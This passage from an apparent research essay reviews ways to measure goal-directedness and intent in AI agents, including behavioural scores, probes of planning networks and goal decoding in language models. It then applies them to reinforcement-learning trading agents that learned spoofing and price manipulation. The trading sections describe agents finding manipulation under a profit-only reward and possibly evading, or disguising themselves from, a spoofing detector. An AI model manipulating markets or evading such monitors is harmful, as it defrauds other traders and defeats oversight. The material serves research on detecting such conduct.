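
The score depends heavily on which variables the investigator chooses. Any deterministic policy can be predicted perfectly by assuming it wants to take the actions it takes, so a score for the actions themselves is worthless. If the investigator leaves out the variable the agent is pursuing, the score may be misleadingly low. Two nearly identical policies can also get very different scores if one different move at the start takes them to different parts of the environment.

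Computing the score requires running other policies in the environment, so an exchange's order records would not be enough without a simulator. The computation may be impractical in large environments.

Finally, the policy that is best at avoiding an outcome scores as high as the policy that is best at achieving it. MacDermott and colleagues mention a simple correction, making the score negative whenever a policy does worse than chance.

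### Measures that start from competence or from training

Low scores can reflect a lack of skill. When Arghal and colleagues tested a language model in simple mazes, its share of optimal moves fell steadily as its distance from the goal increased, up to about 20 steps. Its instructions had not changed, so the decline probably doesn't show that it was less directed at the goal when it was further away.

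*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures an agent against its own abilities. The researchers estimate what the agent can do, then work out how well it would perform on a larger task if it used those abilities fully. A score of 1 means the agent performed that well, and 0 means it did no better than random choice. In one task, the model builds towers from blocks. A model that measures blocks poorly will not build the best tower, but it can still score 1 if it does as well as its measuring allows.

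This score is useful when somebody has assigned the task and wants to know whether the agent is trying. It works less well for detecting an aim that nobody assigned. Suppose an investigator treats raising the price as the task, and the agent can place any of the four orders. Choosing at random raises the price 55% of the time. The small decoy's score is then (0.50 − 0.55)/(0.90 − 0.55) = −0.14, as if the agent were trying to keep the price down.

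Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, do without a named goal altogether. They imagine two ways of producing a policy. One draws a reward function at random and finds a nearly optimal policy for it, and the other draws a policy at random. The score is the ratio of the probabilities that each would produce the policy in question:

G(π) = P(π | random reward) / P(π | random policy)

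Since these probabilities are hard to calculate, Xu and Rivera produce many policies both ways and train a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier gives probability p that a policy came from a reward function, then G = p/(1 − p). Other versions use reward functions that give rewards in only a few places, which should favour policies that plan further ahead.

The test used 10,000 small random environments with ten states each. The most informative feature was whether a policy stayed in the same state, which policies trained on a reward did less often. The same features were not enough to distinguish policies trained on sparse rewards from those trained on rewards everywhere.

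The classifiers failed an important check in a simulated taxi game. Xu and Rivera altered 70 to 80 of a trained taxi's actions so that it got stuck in loops, but the classifiers gave it nearly the same score.

They also fine-tuned the language model LLaMA-2-7B on maths problems, training some models on the error for every token (a short piece of text) and others on the error for one random token. A classifier given the models' internal activity could still tell the two kinds of training apart when the models had learned from a different set of problems. The training method therefore leaves a detectable trace, but it is much less clear whether that trace has anything to do with goals, and Xu and Rivera acknowledge that they have no independent standard for checking this.

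Even a perfect version of the measure would not distinguish the decoy agent from the market maker. With one choice between two actions, a random reward function favours each action half the time and a random policy picks each half the time, so both agents score 1, which is no evidence either way. A larger market might give higher scores, but they would show only that an agent was pursuing some goal.

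Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. In a maze with no cheese, no route is better than another for finding some, so a mouse searching for cheese looks the same as one wandering. MEG gives both mice zero, but zero is also the highest possible score in that maze. Similarly, a trader that wrongly believes its decoys move the price has zero scope of agency over the price and zero MEG, although its conduct could amount to attempted manipulation.

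Rajcic and Søgaard also ask how anyone could distinguish wanting cheese from wanting this piece of cheese, or cheese with olives. This seems less serious for a regulator, who can test for the outcome named in the charge. Their objection about multiple agents is harder to answer. The methods treat everything outside the agent as chance, which Cano Córdoba and colleagues defend as long as the probabilities are accurate. But in a market, those probabilities will change as other traders learn from the agent's orders.

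### When the scores and the reasons disagree

The three methods often disagree about how strongly each of the four choices in the decoy market is directed at the price rise:

| Choice | Intention quotient | MEG (maximum 1.39) | Score relative to ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sale | 0 | 1.39 | −1.57 |
| Small decoy | 0.56 | 0.01 | −0.14 |
| Standard decoy | 0.89 | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| Largest decoy | 1.00 | 1.39 | 1.00 |

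The plain sale gets the maximum MEG because it is the best way to keep the price flat. The small decoy scores almost nothing because assuming that the agent cares only about the price, in either direction, predicts this choice hardly better than guessing. If we instead assume that the agent cares about profit, and an unwanted purchase costs $20, the same choice is perfectly predictable and scores 1.39. The agent pursues the price rise as a means to profit, and stops when the extra risk costs more than the extra chance of a rise is worth.

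More data can make the scores worse. In the version with one size of decoy, suppose the investigator observes both agents in two equally common markets. Other traders react to large orders 90% of the time in the first and 10% of the time in the second, and the agents know which market they are in. The decoy is worth $3.50 in the first market and loses $0.50 in the second, so the decoy agent shows it only in the first. The market maker earns $1.00 by posting its order in either market.

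| | Decoy agent | Market maker |
|---|---|---|
| Intention quotient for the price rise | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| MEG for the price rise (maximum 0.69) | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Directly intends the price rise (2024 causal definition) | Yes | No |

Both scores rank the honest agent, a market maker, as more directed at the price rise than the manipulator, which uses a decoy order. The market maker posts its order even where the price will hardly react, which looks like determination to move the price. The manipulator scores lower because it stops showing the decoy when a rise is unlikely. Yet stopping then is the best evidence that it showed the decoy to cause the rise, and an intervention test would count it as such.

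An investigator could get a better answer from MEG by comparing two hypotheses about profit. Both agents score 0.69 on the first, which uses each agent's full profit. The second leaves out what the agent earns from the price rise. The market maker still scores 0.69, because its profit never depended on the price. The decoy agent's score drops to zero, because it is left with only a risk of loss, which is the same in both markets and can't explain why it shows the decoy in only one.

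This comparison requires no retraining, but the investigator must know how each agent makes money and must observe each agent in markets that differ in the right way. The comparison also fails if the exchange pays the $3 rebate for large orders, because the decoy agent would then post in both markets with or without the price rise and would score 0.69 under both hypotheses, like the market maker.

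## Whether a policy trained without a planner contains plans

Ashton's legal definitions of intent require an agent to foresee the result, but scores based on behaviour don't show what the agent expected to happen. A model-free agent is built without a planner or a model of its market, but training may have produced something that serves the same function and lets the agent foresee results.

Some agents plan because their designers built in a planning algorithm. MuZero, a game-playing system, searches through possible future moves before it picks one. A network without such an algorithm may still learn to represent future actions and use those representations to choose the next one. Behaviour can also look planned when nothing inside the agent represents the future. If the Q-learning agent chose separately whether to post the decoy, sell its shares and withdraw the order, it would seem to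 be following a plan. But at each step it would only be looking up stored values that already include later rewards.

### Plans in a box-pushing puzzle

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examined a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one move to the next. The network had learned from 250 million moves without an explicit model of the game. By the paper's definition, an agent plans if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence.

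The researchers looked for such sequences with linear probes, simple classifiers trained to predict a particular fact from a network's internal activity. For each square of the grid, one probe predicted whether the agent would later step onto it, and from which side. Another predicted whether a box would leave the square, and in which direction. Both did far better than probes given only the board, so the network held information about its own future moves and their effects.

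The plans also improved when the agent had more time to compute before its first move. In one set of levels, the nearest target lay at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target lay at the far end. An agent that pushed the nearest box straight onto the nearest target would block the corridor and lose. The agent solved at least half the levels without extra time when the corridor was two squares long, but it needed three extra steps of computation to do the same when the corridor was 14 squares long. One would expect this if the agent were searching back along the corridor.

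A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also edited the plans. They built levels with a short and a long route, then changed the network's activity by adding the patterns that the probes associated with the long route. The agent then walked the long way in 90% to 99% of levels, depending on which layer they edited, and pushed a box the long way in 56% to 81%. Random patterns of similar size worked in at most 34% of levels.

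*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) tested another network of the same design on harder levels. The paper's box probe predicted moves up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. The table gives each probe's F1 score, an accuracy measure out of 100, and how often an edit based on the probe changed the agent's action as intended.

| What the probe predicted | F1 score | Edit worked |
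|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Which box would move next | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Which target would be filled next | 54.3 | 4.6% |

The success rate for boxes rises to 82.5% if an edit only has to work for one direction that doesn't obviously ruin the level. The other probes predicted the future fairly well but gave the researchers little control over it.

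Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, attribute the difference to the probes having picked up some information that was correlated with the plan but didn't drive it. They instead found 59 individual channels in the network that stored routes for the agent and the boxes. Erasing the information these channels carried over from earlier steps reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Editing the channels that stored the agent's route changed its action in 53.2% of cases, while the best result with the old probe was 20.7%. An investigator with only the old probe could easily have concluded that the agent's planned route hardly influenced its moves.

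The network had also learned part of a model of the game. Some of its weights extend a route by one square in the direction of travel. When a route runs into a wall, the same weights pass a negative signal back along it, which removes the last few steps and lets another route emerge. When two routes compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

However, the network's aims differ from what training rewarded. Training deducted 0.1 points for each move, so shorter routes earned more, but the channels don't record a route's length. The agent usually takes short routes because its search extends every path at the same speed and the short ones connect first. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make it take the longer of two routes. An investigator therefore can't infer the network's aims from its reward function, even when the network plans and generally does what the reward encouraged.

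Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a second type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they say it remains unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. Sokoban strongly rewards looking ahead, unlike a market in which the agent makes one choice and collects its profit.

### When an agent must have a world model

Two general mathematical results show what a sufficiently capable agent must have learned. *Robust agents learn causal world models* considers an agent that stays close to optimal when someone changes its environment and tells it what has changed. If the agent can do this for a large enough set of changes, covering every relevant variable, its policies almost always contain enough information to recover a causal model of the environment. When the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion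 to the agent's shortfall.

The proof covers only decisions that affect the agent's reward directly, rather than through changes to the environment. It applies to a forecaster who is paid for correct predictions, but not to the decoy agent, whose order earns money by moving the price. The paper says the result should extend to such cases, but doesn't prove it.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, do cover agents that act on their surroundings. Their agent accepts many different goals, including sequences of up to n smaller goals. A world model here gives the probability P that an action taken in one state leads to another. If the agent always achieves its goal with at least 1 − δ times the highest possible probability, its choices determine each P to within

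√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

The proof works by offering the agent a choice between incompatible goals. Suppose we could instruct a trader to choose between two goals for its next 100 decoys, at most k price rises or more than k, and to signal its choice with its first action. A competent trader would switch from the second goal to the first as k passed 80, which would reveal that it acts on a probability of about 80% that a decoy raises the price. With δ = 0.1, the formula limits the error in this estimate to 0.06 if the agent can handle sequences of 101 goals. If it can handle only two, the error could be as large as 0.60, making the estimate too inaccurate to use.

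These conditions are hard for a trading policy to meet. It usually has one goal, profit, and nobody can ask it to pursue another. The theorem also requires an environment with fixed probabilities that the agent observes completely. Markets change as traders learn, and each trader sees only part of them. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), addresses incomplete observation, but a policy with a single goal would still not be general.

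Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its action doesn't need a world model. The decoy agent is close to this case because it makes only a single choice. It shows the decoy whenever other traders react more than 20% of the time, so its choice is the same at 25% as at 80%, and we can infer almost nothing from its policy about what it expects.

Even where the theorem applies, it shows only that the policy contains enough information to reconstruct the environment, not that the agent uses this information to plan. The method also recovers the true probabilities, whereas foresight in law concerns the agent's own estimates, which may be wrong. Richens and colleagues offer a variant that recovers the agent's own model, mistakes included, if the agent is nearly optimal by the standards of that model. This could matter for attempted manipulation,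 where a trader may act on a false belief that its decoys work.

### Representing an outcome and acting for it

Research on chess shows that a network can represent a good outcome without acting to reach it. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network inside the chess program Leela Chess Zero without its usual search algorithm. On difficult puzzles that the network solved, a probe identified the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy, and disturbing the activity on that move's destination square made the network much less likely to find the right first move. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varied greatly by position. Leela is weaker evidence than Sokoban about training without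 a planner, because its network learned to imitate the results of a search.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, looked at what the same network would play if it stopped at an earlier layer. In 8,648 puzzles, an earlier layer chose the winning move but the final output was a different move. In these puzzles, the network still represented the future moves of the winning line, and they still influenced the output. In 97% of the puzzles, the network's estimate of its winning chances was higher after the winning move than after the move it chose.

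Most of the winning lines included a sacrifice, and the network's last layers favoured safer play. When Sandmann and colleagues steered the network away from this preference, it found the winning move in 71.7% of the puzzles it had missed. A probe that found the winning line would be misleading evidence for a prosecutor who had to prove that the network was playing for the win.

The same problem arises in the decoy market. Suppose both traders are large networks, and probes show that each predicts that the price will rise 80% of the time after its order. Both foresee the rise, but only the decoy agent posts its order to cause it. A probe can establish foresight, which a behavioural test leaves unproven, but the investigator still needs evidence of purpose.

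Editing the forecast could provide some evidence of whether a policy contains plans. The table shows what each trader would expect to earn from its order after an edit, and what it would then do.

| Edit to the forecast | Decoy agent | Market maker |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3.00, posts | $1.00, posts |
| The price never rises | −$1.00, stops | $1.00, posts |
| Nobody sells to the order | $4.00, posts | $0, no reason to post |
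| Somebody sells to it half the time | −$1.00, stops | $5.00, posts |

The last row shows that a forecast can influence a decision even when the agent isn't aiming for the outcome it forecasts. Raising the decoy agent's forecast of purchases makes it stop, but the purchases are only a side effect that it tolerates. Deleting an outcome from the forecast is more informative. The decoy agent stops if it no longer expects a price rise, and carries on if it no longer expects a purchase.

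Such edits would solve a problem with the intervention tests, which fail when a frozen policy receives no information about a change in its market. An investigator could put the change directly into the network's forecast and test the policy that traded, without retraining it. If the exchange paid the $3 rebate, the investigator would again have to guarantee both the price rise and the rebate, this time in the forecast for the plain sale.

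This assumes that the network has a forecast to edit. It may well have no forecast of the bystander's loss, which never affected its reward, so probes are unlikely to help much with oblique intent.

### How well researchers can read goals in 2026

Probes and edits work less well on language models than on the Sokoban network. Arghal and colleagues also probed the internal activity of their maze-navigating language model. In 11-by-11 mazes, a linear probe identified 39% of the squares correctly, and a more flexible probe identified 76%. A simple probe's failure to find information is therefore poor evidence that an agent lacked it.

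On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the map decoded from the model, which suggests that many of its errors came from an inaccurate internal map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. Plans were harder to decode. After the model had finished reasoning, a decoder predicted its next move correctly 66% of the time, but no decoder got the next five moves right in more than about 7% of cases (guessing would succeed in 0.1%). Editing the activity in a single layer did not change the model's moves, so Arghal and colleagues had to edit every layer at once to change them.

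The best results so far come from computer programming. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave a language model lists of two to four operations to program, such as checking whether a word is a palindrome. From the activity of a small set of the model's components, they could produce a plain-English description of the operation it was about to write. Descriptions taken three tokens before the model began writing the operation were right at least 90% of the time. When they copied the same activity into the model as it wrote a program in another language, it wrote the matching operation in up to 96% of cases.

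The method was much less reliable elsewhere. When the model had to infer a rule from examples, the description contained the correct rule in 36% of cases on average across 39 tasks. The rate was above 80% for antonyms and below 20% for translation into Spanish or German. The researchers also tried the method on a model that gave harmful advice after training on risky financial tips. Some descriptions suggested drastic advice before the model wrote anything, but they didn't always match the answer that followed.

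Edits can also miss a component's role because a network has other routes to the same result. When Sen Sharma and colleagues stopped the 122 most important components from reading the task, the model still completed most operations. Its performance fell sharply only when they blocked 250. An investigator who blocked only the 122 might have wrongly ruled out components that normally carried the goal.

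For now, these methods can read the next step from a network when researchers know what to look for and can check the result against what the network does. In a spoofing case, researchers would have to find an aim that nobody assigned to a network trained on market data, and none of these studies attempted that. Finding such an aim would be useful support for a behavioural test, but failing to find one shouldn't clear a firm.

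The timing of a plan may also cause trouble under the spoofing ban, which requires intent to cancel when the order is placed. The Sokoban network carries its plan from move to move. Sen Sharma and colleagues argue that their language model instead works out its current goal repeatedly, by rereading the task and comparing it with what it has already written. A trader built that way might contain no trace of the cancellation when it places its order, yet still cancel every time its shares have sold.

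## Trading agents that learn to manipulate prices

Several researchers have trained trading agents that appear to manipulate prices, with money as their only reward. Nobody has yet found a manipulative aim by inspecting a trading network, but these simulated markets are good places to try the behavioural tests. How much we can learn from each experiment depends on what the designer built into the agent, because an agent that can choose an action called "spoof" only has to learn that spoofing is profitable.

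### Manipulation supplied by the designer

*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) describes an agent that can place honest or manipulative orders. The market is a small grid in which each square represents a different holding of two futures contracts, and the agent moves between squares by buying or selling. An obstacle represents a contract that is hard to trade. The agent can't get past it with honest orders, but can shift it to another square with a manipulative one. From one starting square, the agent needs four honest moves to reach its target, but only two manipulative ones.

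Spoofing was among the best actions in most squares when manipulative orders cost about the same as honest ones. Raising the cost of every manipulative order from the usual 1 to 4.53 left only honest actions among the best. Some manipulative actions were still among the best when the manipulation failed half the time, or even nine times in ten.

The researchers chose this grid because manipulation could be optimal in it, and they calculated the best policy from known probabilities instead of letting an agent find it by trial and error. Their result therefore concerns incentives, which helps a regulator set a fine, but it gives little evidence about whether a trading agent would learn to spoof by itself.

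The spoofer in *The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets*, a 2024 paper by Gu, Wang and colleagues, learns even less of its strategy. Each time it enters the market, it posts a buy order for 200 units just below the best existing bid. The learning algorithm chooses only the price at which the spoofer offers a single unit for sale.

### An agent that put the pieces together

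In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) gave a Q-learning agent the individual actions needed for spoofing, but not the sequence. The agent could buy immediately, sell what it held, place a buy order slightly below the market, refresh that order, cancel its orders or do nothing, and each of these actions has honest uses. Its reward was its realised profit minus a small charge for every request it sent to the exchange. It traded in a simulated stock market with 1,000 traders who acted on their own valuations of the stock and ten fast traders who predicted short-term price moves from the order book.

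A restricted version of the agent that could only buy immediately, sell or wait earned $405 a day on average. With all six actions, the agent earned between about $24,000 and $121,000 a day, depending on the size of its waiting buy orders.

Byrd concludes that the agent had learned to spoof. Its profits were similar to those of a spoofing program Byrd had written by hand, and they came mainly from the fast traders who read the order book. A recognizer trained on the hand-written spoofer also gave the agent's behavior an average score of 0.755 out of 1.

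The agent discovered the manipulation only partly on its own. The refresh action, which moves a waiting order to keep it near the market price, comes from the hand-written spoofer's routine. But the agent still had to learn when to use it, and the reward had no term for misleading anyone.

The evidence about purpose is suggestive at best. The restricted agent earned much less, but it could no longer use waiting orders at all, honestly or not. A better experiment would replace the ten fast traders with traders who ignore the order book, then retrain the agent with all six actions. If the agent stopped placing large buy orders, we could conclude that it had been placing them to make the fast traders react. In the existing results, the agent occasionally suffered catastrophic losses, which Byrd attributes to large buy orders that traded by accident. This hints that the orders were not meant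 to trade, since a completed purchase would not usually be a catastrophe for an honest buyer.

### Training with a recognizer

Byrd mainly wanted to stop the agent from learning to spoof, which is difficult to do with an ordinary penalty because no single action is forbidden. Byrd therefore ran the hand-written spoofer in the simulated market, cut every trader's activity into runs of 20 actions, and labelled the spoofer's runs. This produced 2.6 million examples, of which about 3.2% were spoofing.

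The recognizer is a small neural network whose only inputs are whether each action places or cancels an order and whether that order is to buy or sell. Prices and quantities added nothing useful. On about 520,000 examples kept back for testing, it wrongly flagged 36 honest runs and missed one spoofing run.

Byrd used the recognizer's score, Θ, in two ways:

- Reward shaping multiplies the reward for closing a profitable position by 1 − Θ. If the last 20 actions score 0.9, a profit of $100 counts as $10.
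- Action reranking works before the agent acts. The program adds each possible action to the recent history, obtains a score, and multiplies the action's estimated value by 1 − Θ. The agent picks actions at random but favours those with higher values, so a suspicious action usually becomes less likely.

The second method has a flaw when an action's estimated value is negative. Multiplying −5 by 0.1 gives −0.5, which makes a suspicious and unprofitable action more likely. Subtracting a penalty would avoid this.

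| Agent | Recognizer's average score | Agent's daily profit | Daily loss of each fast trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest policy, written by hand | 0.000 | $517 | $1,654 |
| Restricted agent | 0.000 | $405 | $1,776 |
| Agent with all six actions | 0.755 | $61,764 | $756,587 |
| The same, with action reranking | 0.043 | $21,871 | $83,964 |
| The same, with reward shaping | 0.072 | $19,987 | $86,130 |

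The last column leaves out the fast trader closest to the exchange, which did better than the others. Both methods cut the recognizer's score by more than 90%, kept about a third of the profit, and eliminated the catastrophic losses.

Byrd concludes that the guided agents made respectable profits without learning to spoof. That optimism is hard to share, because the last column shows that the fast traders still lost about fifty times as much alongside the guided agents as they did alongside an honest one.

 

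Waiting orders may simply be a better way to trade, or the agents may have found a form of manipulation that the recognizer doesn't cover. The low scores don't show which explanation is right, because training rewarded the agents for keeping the scores low. Retraining the agents among traders who ignore the order book would be a better test.

The recognizer had also learned an easy distinction. It separated one spoofing program from the other traders in the simulation, and Byrd lists no market maker among them. In the invented market, the decoy agent and the market maker place and cancel the same orders, so a recognizer that receives only this order data would have little basis for telling them apart. Byrd acknowledges that the method can inhibit only what the recognizer detects, and cites earlier work in which a spoofing agent learned to disguise itself as a market maker. Kurshan, Balch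 and Byrd (2025) later proposed, in *The Agentic Regulator*, several layers of checks run by firms, regulators and independent auditors, so an agent would at least have to evade more than one detector.

Most of the harm in Byrd's market was a side effect. The per-trader gains and losses cancel out when multiplied by the number of traders in each group. The ten fast traders together lost about $7 million a day because of the unguided agent's orders. The agent collected less than 1% of this, and the rest went to the 1,000 other traders. Like the bystander's loss in the decoy example, these transfers never affected the agent's reward.

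### Manipulation without a decoy

An agent can also manipulate a market through ordinary trades. Shearer and Rauterberg (2022), in *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, studied a trader who also gains when a benchmark moves. A benchmark is a published figure, calculated from market activity, that determines what other contracts pay. The trader learned some of its manipulative strategies through deep reinforcement learning. It made less from trading but gained significantly from the benchmark, at the expense of anyone with the opposite interest in it. Gu and colleagues cite this work to illustrate that an agent rewarded only for profit can find manipulative practices.

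The agent's purpose should be fairly easy to test here. If the tester fixes the benchmark at the value it would have had without the agent's trades, the agent can no longer offset its worse trading results by moving the benchmark. An agent retrained under this condition should return to trading normally.

Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, removed even the benchmark. Their agent buys and sells a single asset over 21 steps and must make a round trip, meaning that it starts and finishes with no holding. It can profit only from the difference between what it pays and what it receives. The prices follow three equations:

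```
market price           S(t) = S(t−1) + f(v(t)) + σ × noise
price the agent gets   S(t−1) + κ × v(t)
permanent impact       f(v) = θ × sign(v) × |v|^δ
```

Here v(t) is the amount the agent buys in step t, and is negative when it sells. The permanent impact f moves the market price for everyone afterwards. The temporary impact, κv, makes the agent's own trade more expensive and then disappears. Volatility, σ, sets the size of the random price movements. The researchers used θ = 0.0001, κ = 0.0003 and δ = 0.1, and limited each trade to 15 units.

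The low value of δ makes manipulation possible, because a large trade then moves the price only slightly more than a small one. Suppose the agent buys 0.05 units in each of the first 20 steps and sells the whole unit in the last step. Each purchase raises the price by about 0.000074, so all 20 raise it by 0.00148. The large sale lowers it by only 0.0001. The expected gain from the price movement is 0.00078 and temporary impact costs 0.00032, which leaves an expected profit of 0.00046.

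The researchers trained their agent with an actor and a critic, as in the CoinRun experiments. The agent received only its holding, the time and the current price. After 500 practice rounds, it had learned to buy for 20 steps and sell everything at the end. The researchers compared it with a model-based method that knew the correct equations but had to estimate θ, κ and δ from 500 or 5,000 simulated orders before calculating a strategy. The table gives average profits over 1,000 test rounds, and the averages for the model-based method also cover 100 repetitions of the estimation.

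| Volatility | Model-free agent, 500 rounds | Model-based, 500 orders | Model-based, 5,000 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0168 | 0.0011 (could be chance) | −0.5942 | −0.4082 |
| 0.0030 | 0.0005 | −0.2562 | 0.0001 |
| 0.0020 | 0.0005 | −0.1071 | 0.0013 |

At the middle volatility, the agent did better than the model-based method even when that method had ten times as much data. Noise made the parameters hard to estimate, and a strategy based on wrong estimates can be very costly. For example, underestimating κ makes large trades seem cheaper than they are. At the lowest volatility, 5,000 orders were enough for good estimates, and the model-based method did better than the agent.

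At the highest volatility, no method made a profit that the researchers could distinguish from chance. This level is the most realistic of the three because they derived it from Microsoft's share price. The expected profit from a given round trip doesn't depend on volatility, so manipulation is still profitable in principle, but it is much harder to learn or detect. Given how widely the agent's results varied at this level, a tester would need about 29,000 rounds, rather than 1,000, for an average profit of 0.0005 to be statistically significant by the usual standard.

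### Would the agent stop?

Tsaknaki and colleagues did not test why their agent trades, but their model is simple enough that we can calculate what such a test should find. The calculation below is an illustration, not one of their experiments.

The expected cash flow from a round trip is

E = −Σ f(v(t)) × (sum of all later trades) − κ Σ v(t)².

A purchase therefore helps if the agent is a net seller afterwards. Suppose the tester makes permanent impact linear by setting δ to 1. Because all the trades add up to zero, the first term becomes (θ/2) Σv², and the whole expression becomes

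E = (θ/2 − κ) Σv² = −0.00025 Σv².

This is negative for any trading at all, so the best policy is not to trade. Purchases still raise the price, but selling the same amount lowers it again by just as much. If the tester removes permanent impact altogether, the expected cash flow is −κΣv², or −0.0003 Σv², and the best policy is again not to trade. For the round trip in the example, the results are:

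| Permanent impact | Expected profit | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| As in the paper (δ = 0.1) | 0.00046 | Trade |
| Linear (δ = 1) | −0.00026 | Don't trade |
| None | −0.00032 | Don't trade |

If an agent stops trading when retrained in a market where trades have no price impact, the original agent was trading for the price response. If it stops when retrained in a market with linear price impact, the original was, more specifically, relying on small trades moving the price disproportionately.

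This test removes the price response, whereas Ward and colleagues' definition guarantees the outcome. That definition is harder to apply here because this agent, unlike the decoy agent, starts with nothing to sell, so a policy of not trading would earn nothing even if the price were certain to rise. The investigator needs a reference policy that trades, such as buying half a unit in each of the first two steps and selling the whole unit in the last. In the ordinary market, this policy loses about 0.0003. If the price rose as it does under the agent's policy, it would gain about 0.0010, more than the agent's own 0.00046. With this reference policy, the agent meets the definition of intending the price to rise.

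The reward used in training could confound the test. The published formula sets the reward at each step to S(t)v(t) − κv(t)², which favors buying at any positive price, whether or not the purchase moves the market. The researchers use this formula to explain why the agent buys first, and when they reversed the sign of the first term, it sold first instead. An agent retrained with the published reward might therefore keep buying in a market without price impact. For the same reason, the original agent may not have bought in order to raise the price. A tester should instead reward the cash from the completed round trip, in both the original market and the changed ones.

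The model also makes the test unusually easy, because the price has no trend and the agent has no other reason to trade. In a real market, an agent might buy because it has good reason to expect the price to rise. It would then keep trading in both changed markets, and the test would correctly show that its trading didn't depend on its influence over the price.

### From moving the price to cancelling an order

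Even a clear result would show only that the agent traded in order to move the price. That is relevant to a charge of manipulation, but it would not establish spoofing, because the spoofing ban requires an intent to cancel the order and every order in this model is executed.

Byrd's agent chooses when to cancel, and its policy is small enough to inspect. It describes its situation with at most seven yes-or-no facts, such as whether it holds stock and whether it has orders waiting, so there are at most 128 situations and, with six actions, 768 stored values. An investigator could look up whether the agent is committed to cancelling. But Byrd's hand-written honest policy also cancels whenever it has an order waiting, so the investigator would still have to find out whether the agent would have valued a trade.

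*Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, 2023) offers a way to calculate this with a model of a market maker's learning algorithm. The algorithm can post an order for one share, post a large order, trade immediately or wait. Its reward is its trading profit minus a penalty that grows with the square of its holding. Suppose it has shares to sell. It can post a large buy order, which makes the order book look "buy-heavy", and then offer a share for sale while other traders are keen to buy.

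This manipulation works without any change in price, because the algorithm gains by selling sooner. In *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges*, García Arenas (2025) reports that, in Nasdaq data from April 2023, an order to sell Cisco shares had a 1.5% chance of trading within a second when the order book was balanced and a 3.8% chance when it was buy-heavy. A test that removed only the effect on price would miss this motive, so the tester would have to hold the chance of a sale constant instead.

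Cartea and colleagues' main result is a proof that, under certain conditions on these probabilities, the best policy manipulates the order book if the penalty for holding shares is within a certain range. The proof assumes that a large order usually tilts the book. It doesn't depend on training a particular algorithm, because any algorithm that finds the best policy will learn to manipulate. All six Nasdaq stocks they examined had such a range. When they added a second learning market maker that trained during live trading, the two algorithms learned to take advantage of each other's misleading orders.

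Orders in this model expire automatically, so the algorithm never decides to cancel. García Arenas instead compares the algorithm's expected future reward if the large order trades with its expected reward if the order doesn't. An algorithm with a heavy penalty for holding shares has a higher expected reward if the order doesn't trade, and the thesis calls this spoofing. One with a lighter penalty has a higher expected reward if the order trades, because it can quickly resell the share in the tilted market. The thesis calls this manipulation for a round trip, although the 2023 paper called both kinds spoofing. The distinction matters under the US ban because it is hard to say that a trader who hopes an order will trade intends to cancel it first.

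### Mixed motives

The algorithm that benefits from a trade has two reasons to post its large order, and many real trading agents might too. Suppose the decoy agent could resell any shares it bought at a profit of $10, as the market maker does. Posting the order would then earn $5, with $4 from the higher price and $1 from purchases. As with the exchange's rebate, a plain sale would earn as much only if the price rise and the purchases were both guaranteed, so the agent intends both by the 2024 definition.

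Retraining the agent in a market where the price doesn't respond would not reveal the first motive, because the order would still earn $1. The agent would also gain from a trade in every setting, which would make a spoofing charge difficult even though 80% of its profit comes from misleading other traders.

A tester could measure the two motives by charging a fee for each large order and raising it until the retrained agent stops:

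| Market | Fee at which the agent stops |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | $5 |
| Price doesn't respond | $1 |
| Nobody sells to the order | $4 |

At a fee of $2, the agent posts its order only if the price responds. The fees add up here because the two sources of profit are independent. If a higher price also made the purchased shares easier to resell, some of the profit would depend on both sources, and the tester couldn't assign it to either.

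The size of an order can provide further evidence of intent. García Arenas notes that in the model at most one share of a large order can trade, so a large order brings no more immediate profit than an order for one share. A market maker with no interest in tilting the book would have no reason to post the large order, which counters the argument that manipulation for a round trip is just a by-product of making markets. A tester could offer a real agent a small order with the same prospects of trading as its large one. If the agent still preferred the large order, the extra size would need another explanation.

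The balance of motives can also change with the market. In Gu and colleagues' most liquid market, where large trades barely move the price, the best version of their spoofer offered its unit 10 price steps above its estimate of the asset's value. It sold often at a small profit, much like an ordinary trader. In the least liquid market, it asked for 140 steps above its estimate, sold less often and relied on its decoy to raise the price. A simpler version always asked for one step above its estimate. It made money in every market, even though its low offers outweighed the effect of its 200-unit decoy buy order and pushed prices down. A profitable agent that posts decoys may therefore not be profiting from them, so the tester should also measure what it earns without them.

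## Pricing agents that learn high prices

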